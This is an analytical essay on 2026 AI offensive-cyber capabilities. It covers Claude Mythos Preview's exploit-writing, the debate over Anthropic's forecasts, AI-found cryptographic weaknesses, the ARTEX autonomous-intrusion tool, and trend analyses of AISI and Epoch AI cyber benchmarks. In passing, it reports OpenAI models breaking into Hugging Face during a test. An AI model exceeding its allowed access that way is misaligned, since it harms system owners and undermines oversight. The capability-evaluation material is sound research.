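Graham's remark suggests that the red team learned what the model could do by using it. But the people training the model seem to have expected something unusual before then. The system card mentions "early indications" during training that the model would have very strong general abilities. These worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The people training it do not seem to have known how much of the improvement would be in hacking, which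 Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do.

Mozilla provides some evidence from outside Anthropic. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that open-source projects had mostly known AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop" just a few months earlier, but that the bugs were suddenly "very good". Mozilla was Anthropic's partner in this work, but it also had to read the reports and fix the bugs, so it had good reason to notice whether they were real. Mozilla had already received useful reports from Opus 4.6, so the improvement it describes was spread over at least two models rather than coming in a single leap in April.

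### Whether to believe Anthropic's surprise

Anthropic benefits when people find its model astonishing, because a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, especially for a company that presents itself as the careful developer. It also benefits from saying that nobody trained the model to write exploits, because a company looks less responsible for a dangerous skill it didn't set out to create. Marcus, who had no access to the model, made an early bet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that it was "probably not as bad as they say".

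Others thought the incentives discouraged exaggeration. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that AI companies play down their warnings more often than they exaggerate them, and that Anthropic's claims would not have brought it attention if others could not readily confirm them. Exaggeration would also have been risky. Wiblin estimated that Anthropic was giving up billions of dollars in revenue by holding the model back. Tangermann reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that the company would have "a serious credibility problem" if the threats did not materialise.

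thezvi has the better argument about the model's abilities. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and called it "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder reported that AISI found the model well ahead of even its faster estimate of the trend. But nobody outside Anthropic can verify what its staff expected three months earlier, because the only evidence is the staff's own account.

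Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate their surprise. Surprise makes the model sound more impressive, but a company that asks the public to trust its foresight does not want to seem unprepared. Both tendencies are visible in the April post. Near the beginning, Carlini and colleagues stress how quickly the abilities emerged. Near the end, they write that "it should be no surprise" that models are getting much better at writing exploits, since the work mostly involves combining known techniques. These statements are compatible if the writers expected the improvement but not its speed. That is probably the fairest reading of the episode, though it relies on an account the company gave afterwards.

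### The cryptography findings

The same question came up about a different skill on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unlike the Firefox bugs, which were programmers' mistakes, these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the code would not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government has approved to withstand future quantum computers.

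Anthropic had warned about this four months earlier in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted on July 28. It describes two results that researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One was a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find it. The other was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. But Anthropic warned that ciphers protecting modern systems might contain dormant weaknesses that language models "will soon be able to discover", and that nobody should assume progress would stop there. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world consequences.

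This was a more genuine forecast than the one in March. Anthropic stated in the July post that these were the strongest attacks it had found so far, so it was not hinting at a worse one it already had. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced on December 2 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in current use. If Anthropic made its own discovery after the July post, as the post implies, "soon" meant about four months or less. The forecast was still vague, since Anthropic wrote only that such weaknesses "might" exist and gave no probability or date.

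Another apparent forecast from that July came after the event. On July 20, researchers from Anthropic and four universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). They wrote in the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, that AI attacks "may soon match, and in places exceed, the published state of the art". Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, so at least one result had exceeded the published state of the art a month before the abstract was released. As in March, a developer's staff published a prediction when the company already had the result.

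OpenAI does not appear to have published any forecast of the cryptography findings. Its warnings in late 2025 concerned break-ins and software vulnerabilities. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have predicted the findings a year ahead, when a forecast would have been most useful. Anthropic wrote in July that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

Outsiders cannot tell exactly how early or late the findings came, because the companies are withholding the discovery dates. Even with full access, the date of a discovery might be hard to determine. Mythos Preview took a week to find its attack on the weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A forecaster would have to decide in advance whether to count the date the model found the attack or the date the researchers became confident in it.

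The companies' security plans give a rough idea of what they had expected. Both had planned to move their systems to the post-quantum standards several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Officials in the United States and Britain, thinking of quantum computers, had set a goal of the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. A company that seriously expected AI to find flaws in working cryptography within months would have had a strong reason to start sooner. The old schedule may also reflect cost, unready suppliers or the official deadline. But the companies presumably chose it before they knew about the weaknesses, so it is better evidence of their expectations than anything their staff could say afterwards.

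## The view that predictions of danger ran ahead of the harm

A developer can forecast a model's test scores fairly well and still be wrong about what people will do with it. Sceptics think this happened in 2026. Anthropic warned US officials in March to expect large-scale cyberattacks, but by June no catastrophe had followed, even after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with similar scores.

### From a test score to a harm

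The argument is older than Mythos Preview. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) pointed out that a test can show whether a model can do something harmful, but not whether criminals would bother to use that ability or how much damage they would do. They both worked at the technology company Cisco, and they gave two examples of abilities that experts had feared but that had led to little harm.

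One was phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people out of passwords or money. Researchers had warned since at least 2018 that language models would automate it, and later studies found that models wrote such emails well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing the emails was probably not what had limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their emails implausible so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, researchers were testing the wrong skill when they measured how convincing a model's emails were.

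The other case was adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as photographs, with calculated changes that make an AI system misread them. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of hardly any documented cases of criminals using the technique to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera tended to do something simpler, like wearing a mask.

They proposed assessing cyber risk the way engineers assess other risks, by identifying a specific misuse and estimating how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. A benchmark helps to estimate frequency, since criminals are more likely to use a model that works reliably. But frequency also depends on whether the model makes an attack cheaper, lets one person attack many targets at once, can be used without much skill, and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who takes up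 the technique, whether it allows new kinds of attack, and how many more people become able to carry out attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of them and got between 33% and 55% right. Despite these scores, the researchers rated the risk as only moderate, because this kind of help saved a skilled attacker some time but did not enable a novice to carry out a whole attack.

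Lukošiūtė and Swanda's method can also mislead. They concede that AI-written phishing meets most of their conditions for adoption, so someone using their checklist in 2022 would have predicted a wave of phishing that did not come. They also discuss the objection that nobody can tell in advance which ability will become dangerous, which would make broad testing useful as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must choose what to work on somehow.

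CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* applied similar reasoning to Mythos Preview. It called fears of autonomous AI attacks "understandable, but misplaced", because AI was mostly making existing methods faster and cheaper. In 82% of the intrusions that defenders detected in 2025, the attackers used no malware. Many got in with stolen or leaked passwords, so they would not have needed the browser exploits that Mythos Preview can write.

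### What Mythos Preview found in the field

The sceptics' best-known evidence about Mythos Preview comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the earlier tools had already found almost everything Mythos Preview could have found.

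SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos report found 18 more vulnerabilities, a record for one curl release, though none was worse than medium severity. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* then announced that the project would fix 22 more in October, including one serious enough for it to bring the release forward. Some of these flaws may have been in newer code, but the 25-year-old one was there in May, and Mythos Preview did not report it. This counts against the model's ability to find bugs, and it also shows that a low count from one tool is poor evidence that a program is safe.

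AISLE, a security startup, went further and questioned whether anyone needed Mythos Preview to find such flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap open models reproduced much of the same analysis when AISLE tested them on the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, objects that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and hinted at what was wrong with it, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole programs.

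False alarms make this difference larger. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* calculated that AISLE's models recognised the flaw in all 18 cases but also raised a false alarm in 12 out of 18. If one function in a thousand had a serious flaw, a tool with that record would find it but would also flag about 666 sound functions, which somebody would have to check.

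Fort replied to the essay's writer that the small models were "toy experiments", and that AISLE's full system had matched or beaten Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws in curl and other well-tested software. AISLE has an interest in this conclusion because it builds such systems, but *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives it some independent support. The researchers put a tiny model inside a hand-built set of checking tools, and the combination found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built parts, the model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program. This suggests that a small model can find many flaws when experts build the right tools around it, but very few alone. As The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted, AISLE's work did not settle whether Mythos Preview was better at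 turning flaws into working attacks, the area where its test scores had risen most.

The strongest evidence against this view is a count of disclosed vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It expected these figures to grow because some vulnerabilities become public long after they are found.

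Spending accounts for an unknown part of this rise. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in computing credits through Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paid for a similar effort. An older model would also have found more flaws if someone had paid for it to read that much more code. To separate the effect of spending from the effect of better models, someone would have to run an old and a new model on the same programs with the same budget. No public benchmark did this for vulnerability discovery when Epoch AI wrote in June.

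These counts don't measure harm either. Each entry is a flaw that someone reported, usually so that the maker could fix it, and a record month may mean defenders are doing well. But publication also helps attackers, who now start scanning for newly announced flaws within minutes, according to CSIS. An organisation that takes months to install updates could be worse off after a spring of record disclosures.

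### Attacks up to December 2026

British figures up to the end of August 2026 supported the sceptics. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 31, 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It had handled 204 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. If the NCSC used the same definition both times, such incidents fell by more than half, even though almost five months of the later year came after the Mythos announcement.

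Evidence of harm grew in the autumn, largely because of a free tool called ARTEX. Its developer released it in July for organisations to test their own security. It uses a language model to carry out the stages of an intrusion with little human help, and criminals were using it by August. In an alert on November 13, reproduced in RedState's *The FBI Just Issued a Chilling Warning About ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), the FBI warned that people "with minimal technical expertise" could use it to attack several targets at once. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies were still circulating.

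On November 24 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks of this kind. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The tools were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the usual ways in as leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems, and weaknesses in the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

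So the sceptics were right about the methods. Anthropic had warned mainly about a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws, and the attackers did not need one. But CSIS had also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and urged policymakers not to plan around them. That advice turned out to be bad, because old methods can do a lot of damage when a machine tries them nonstop on thousands of targets.

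Lukošiūtė and Swanda's forecast was more accurate than either side's. In 2025 they wrote that the risk would rise considerably if somebody released an open-source tool that automated parts of an attack, because so many people could then use it. ARTEX fits that description well. The NCSC had also forecast in 2025 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks by 2027. It expected the increase to affect systems that lacked security updates, but many of the autumn's attackers got in through weak passwords and careless settings that no update would have fixed.

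The most striking numbers come from Japan, where companies must report personal data breaches to a government commission within days of discovering them. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that the commission received 1,256 reports of unauthorised access in all of fiscal 2025 and 830 in the first 16 days of October 2026. The daily rate rose about fifteenfold, from about 3.4 to about 52.

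It is less clear how much of this AI caused. The article suggests that AI tools were behind many of the breaches, but the commission's figures don't record the method. There were also fewer attacks than reports, since one break-in at a cloud provider can force many of its customers to report. A Japanese research institute counted only 193 incidents in October, up 138% from September, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The same story cites an analyst's estimate that Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Attackers everywhere could download the same tools, so part of Japan's surge probably has a local explanation, such as the attackers' choice of targets or a few widely shared suppliers.

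Most of the documented harm in Japan was exposed data. The Straits Times' *Data breach threatens to expose 125,000 staff records across Japan’s police forces* also describes an attack that placed unauthorised orders in seven customers' accounts at the brokerage IwaiCosmo. The firm believed the attack involved AI, and it restored all seven accounts.

On December 5 the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI named no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*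 cites a New York Times report that officials suspect hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to enter systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. US agencies have not confirmed the Chinese link, and China denies it.

Anthropic's warning in March that AI would cause more attacks in 2026 therefore seems to have been at least partly right. Attacks became more frequent and larger before the year ended, even if they were not the catastrophe some people had feared. But the warning concerned Mythos, and nothing in these reports suggests that attackers had it, so Anthropic seems, so far, to have been wrong about which ability would cause the attacks.

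### When a precaution hides the answer

Anthropic could reply that attackers didn't use Mythos Preview because the company had kept the model away from them. That would make the forecast self-defeating, meaning that it led people to prevent the event it predicted. Anthropic expected harm, so it restricted the model and paid its partners to fix their software. If those steps worked, the harm would not have occurred even though the forecast was correct.

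A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a warning is right or wrong. If it is right, an unrestricted model has an 80% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and if it is wrong, the chance is 10%. A year passes without a disaster. The probability that the warning was right is then

with no precaution: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.90) = 18%
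with a precaution that prevents nine disasters in ten: 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.99) = 48%.

A year without the predicted harm is strong evidence against the warning if no precaution was taken, but almost no evidence if a good one was. The disagreement about Mythos Preview is therefore partly about how well the restriction worked.

GPT-5.5 was available to the public, and its launch was uneventful. This is evidence that a model of its ability, with OpenAI's safeguards, does not quickly lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was close in ability to an early version of that model and well behind the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April.

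Riegler and colleagues doubt that restricting one model can achieve much on its own, because an attacker's ability also depends on the tools around the model. They discuss a US export-control order in June that led Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for about three weeks. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the flaws at issue. If similar ability was available elsewhere, the restriction on Mythos Preview cannot have prevented much harm either, so it doesn't explain the quiet spring and summer, which then count more heavily against the warning.

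If a precaution worked, there should also be evidence of people it stopped. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis shows steady demand for help with attacks, but the period it covers ended before the Mythos announcement. A similar count from later in 2026 would be much more informative if it included what the users were trying to do and whether they then succeeded with another model.

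Such evidence is getting harder to collect. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources of information on how attackers use AI, and judges developers' own logs the clearest. But developers publish what suits them, and they cannot see attackers who run open models on their own machines, as many of the autumn's attackers apparently did. Investigators can examine a system after a break-in, but few victims publish the results, and the US Justice Department found that people report only about 15% of cybercrime to the police. A lack of reported attacks with AI-written exploits could mean that nobody recognised the exploits as AI-written.

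Forecasters could reduce the problem by giving two numerical estimates in advance, one of the harm they expect if a model is released generally and one of the harm they expect if it is restricted. The second could be scored even if the restrictions worked. Anthropic does not appear to have published either estimate for Mythos Preview.

The restriction only delays access, so the warning about exploits can be tested again later. Cheng and colleagues estimate that models of this level will become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. If attackers then have such models and still break in mainly with leaked passwords, the warning will look mistaken. Even then, Anthropic could say that its partners had used the delay to fix the worst flaws. To check that, researchers could compare the software that the partners repaired with similar software that nobody had examined. If the delay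 prevented the harm, attackers should be exploiting new flaws far more often in the unexamined software.

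## Whether the 2026 models broke the trend

Meserole thought Mythos Preview was close to what the trend implied, while Anthropic said the model's abilities had emerged very quickly. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement by drawing a trend line through earlier models' results and checking whether Mythos Preview lies near it or well above it.

If a 2026 model lies well above the earlier trend line, that result alone can't show whether progress jumped once or sped up permanently. Progress may have jumped and then returned to its old pace, in which case later models will keep roughly the same lead over the old line. Or it may have sped up permanently, in which case the lead will keep growing. Forecasters need to know which happened, because a single jump makes an old forecast wrong by a fixed number of months, while a faster pace makes the error grow every month.

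### AISI's time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, AISI gives it hacking exercises, each testing a skill such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so it fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results and finds the task length at which the success rate on the curve falls to 80%.

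For the trend, AISI takes the models that were the most capable when they came out and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + t/d

Here t is the release date in months, d is the doubling time, and a sets the height of the line. Every model gets the same 2.5 million tokens per task, so a larger token budget can't explain why a new model falls above the line.

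In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, whether it required success 50% or 80% of the time. That is 2.8-fold growth in a year (2^(12/8)). The February 2026 estimate, for models since late 2024, was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year.

Progress may not have sped up that much in one winter. The trend lines are fitted to few models, so one strong new model can change their slope. AISI recalculated the February estimate, leaving out each model in turn, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for it. The November estimate used even fewer models.

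The British government publicized both estimates. In December 2025 its science department announced, in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the length of some cyber tasks was "roughly doubling every eight months". On April 15, 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told business leaders that capabilities were now doubling every four months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Rounding AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months down to four raises the implied growth from about sixfold a year to eightfold, more than the estimate supported. Kendall may have had newer figures, since AISI had tested Mythos Preview by then.

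Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in the autumn of 2025. Six months of growth would have raised that to about 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 minutes at the faster one. Under the same token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. Those tasks take an expert eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time, but the exaggeration is too small to account for the jump.

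AISI could not work out how far above the trend the two models were, because neither failed often enough on the long tasks to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 80%. In May, AISI was unsure whether the models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Two months later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* called the April results some of the largest jumps AISI had observed since it began testing cyber capabilities in 2023.

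Two companies produced outliers within weeks of each other, which makes the results less likely to be a fluke of one company's training. AISI also concluded when it tested GPT-5.5 that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI's cyber ranges gave a similar result, but they caused some confusion because AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version it had in April completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates an industrial site. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a copy of the model saved later in its development), which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling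 Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the early version of Mythos Preview and half as often as the later one. Epoch AI found that many people who thought the two companies' models were equally good had been looking at results for the early version.

With only ten attempts, the later version of Mythos Preview would lead GPT-5.5 by at least this much nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. The industrial range is slightly better evidence that the later version was stronger, since GPT-5.5 never completed it. The best evidence comes from exploit benchmarks, which have many more tasks.

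### Epoch AI's index

A raw percentage is a poor measure of progress because the same improvement looks large in the middle of a scale and small at either end. Statisticians who design school exams deal with this by estimating an ability for each pupil and a difficulty for each question, choosing the values that best account for all the answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates models in a similar way. On the scale in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gain of 400 points would take a model

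from 1% to 9%,
from 50% to 91%, or
from 90% to 99%.

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI applies the same idea to benchmarks instead of single questions. Most of its fifteen or so benchmarks test whether a model can build exploits, and only one is explicitly about defence. The later Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of a straight line through the best scores since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

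Someone who extended the trend line would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but Anthropic announced it in April. Even the low end of the interval puts the model above the trend, though its lead could be anywhere from about three months to more than a year.

Much of the lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own benchmark of attacks on smart contracts. Without the two exploit benchmarks, Epoch AI would have found it harder to tell the two companies' models apart. Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow a complete hijack. Any maximum above 50% would have given much the same result.

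### Lyptus Research's horizons

Lyptus Research finished its study before Mythos Preview came out, so its results show the trend just before that release, but not whether the model broke it. *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the method. The researchers tested models from GPT-2 (2019) to those of early 2026 on well-known hacking benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks. They measured the length of task that a model completes half the time, a lower success rate than the 80% AISI uses.

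Models' horizons doubled every 9.8 months when measured across all models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those since 2024. The two best models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. Hacking ability was therefore already above its trend in February 2026, two months before the announcement that made people ask whether the trend had broken.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
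|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

### Why the same model can be on trend and far above it

Whether a model looks ahead of trend depends heavily on the trend's starting date, as Lyptus Research's two lines from the same data show. If Opus 4.6's horizon of 3.2 hours grew for a year at the rate since 2024, it would reach 13.8 hours. At the rate since 2019, it would reach 7.5 hours. A model with a 13.8-hour horizon a year after Opus 4.6 would therefore be exactly on trend by the rate since 2024, but almost nine months early by the rate since 2019.

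Either starting date is defensible. A longer record includes more models, but half of it comes from a time when companies built models differently. AISI starts its line in late 2024 because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared then. If progress sped up again in late 2025, a line from 2024 would also be too shallow, and every strong model after the change would look like a break from the trend.

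There is some evidence that the trend broke. The testing firm Irregular reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best models scored close to zero on its hardest private tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and tools around the models. Mythos Preview may have been the most visible result of an acceleration that had begun several months earlier. If so, Meserole was right that there were signs, although a line fitted to earlier results would still have missed the acceleration.

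The choice of skill matters even more. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering. AISI calculated from METR's data that these horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. So Mythos Preview was well above AISI's trend for hacking but only a little above the trend for programming. Epoch AI likewise describes the best scores on its index of general ability as rising linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's testimony relied on a programming test, and it was reasonable to see no great break by that measure.

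Hacking skills also improved at different rates, with Mythos Preview gaining more over Opus 4.6 at writing exploits than at reproducing known vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, which tests the latter, Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6 and treats 95% as the maximum. Mythos Preview scored 83%, so its odds of success relative to that maximum were about twice those of Opus 4.6. On ExploitGym, with the maximum at 65%, its odds were about 14 times as high. The comparison is rough because a given gain in ability does not change the odds equally on every test. But it accounts for the maximum scores, so saturation alone does not explain why Mythos Preview's result looked ordinary on CyberGym and extraordinary on ExploitGym.

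Saturation hid some of the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were near the maximum. AISI's expert-level exercises still left room for higher scores. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on them and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The best models Anthropic and OpenAI had already released to the public, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, scored 48.6% and 52.4%. On these exercises alone, both new models looked like a large improvement, and neither looked ahead of the other.

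### What a larger token budget does to the trend

The 2.5-million-token limit makes AISI's results comparable, but it also affects the slope of the line. In the summer of 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* described what happened when its researchers raised the limit to 50 million. The horizon of the best models went from roughly 2 hours to 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is as much as 13 months of progress, without any change in the models. (The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the figure of 14 is partly an extrapolation.)

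Raising the token limit lengthened newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which made the trend line steeper. An equal gain for every model would have moved the line up without changing its slope, and would have done little harm to a forecast. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a sixfold gain, while the best gained sevenfold. For models from the past year, the line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time was 4.7 months under the small limit, it would be about 2.9 months under the large one, and horizons would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

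AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are where a better model would show its advantage. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens. Earlier models would have gained little from more tokens because they soon got stuck. AISI and Irregular have found that, since November 2025, the best models have been able to make good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than before.

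Lyptus Research saw the same effect. When it raised the token limit from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, The Decoder reported. On Lyptus Research's trend since 2024, an increase of that size would take ten months.

A fixed token limit is best for comparing a new model with an old one, but AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is too low to show what an attacker could do. AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about two dollars per task, and a criminal who expected to steal anything of value would spend more. Much of the growth that AISI's standard trend left out was therefore relevant to the danger.

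A token limit can also make progress look faster than it is. If a new model solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, it will finish more of them before the limit, and its horizon will grow even though it has no new abilities. AISI found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. It also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a smooth curve can hide quite uneven progress across tasks.

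### Whether the pace held after April

Anthropic released Mythos 5, the next model in the series, in June, two months after Mythos Preview. It was only modestly better at cyber tasks, which would fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that reading less likely. In July it got further than any other model on "The Last Ones", slightly ahead of Mythos 5, and both nearly completed the attack on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the best American models were by then reaching step 28.5 of 32 on average, and that the most reliable were completing the range in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI returned to its index that month, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI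 accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) found that both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were very large leaps over the earlier trend and seemed "like a break in the trend".

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which testers had by September, was another large step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

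Scores on two of the unsaturated tests give a rough picture of progress during the year. The ExploitGym scores for the OpenAI models come from OpenAI's own table, as reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 2% | – |
| Mythos Preview | April | 17% | 29% |
| Mythos 5 | June | – | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 30% | 27% |
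| GPT-6 Astra | by September | 42% | 59% |

The largest improvement on ExploitGym came in April. Again taking 65% as the maximum score, the odds of success rose about 14-fold in the two months before Mythos Preview. Progress after that was still fast, but slower, with the odds rising about fivefold in five months or so. On CyScenarioBench, results changed little between April and July and then doubled. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below Mythos 5 on this test, the reverse of their order on AISI's range. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, which built CyScenarioBench, that different companies' scores on it are comparable. But the test has only ten scenarios, so a gap of ten percentage points may mean little.

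OpenAI also reports scores on a newer version of ExploitBench, which uses vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 11.5% on the newer version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, but the models may also have seen published fixes for the old ones in training. If so, memory would account for part of the rise on the original test. The rise from 11.5% to 39% on the newer version is harder to explain that way.

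Not every skill improved. On Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection), GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. That autumn, a forecaster who cared mainly about attacks on well-guarded networks might have said progress had stalled.

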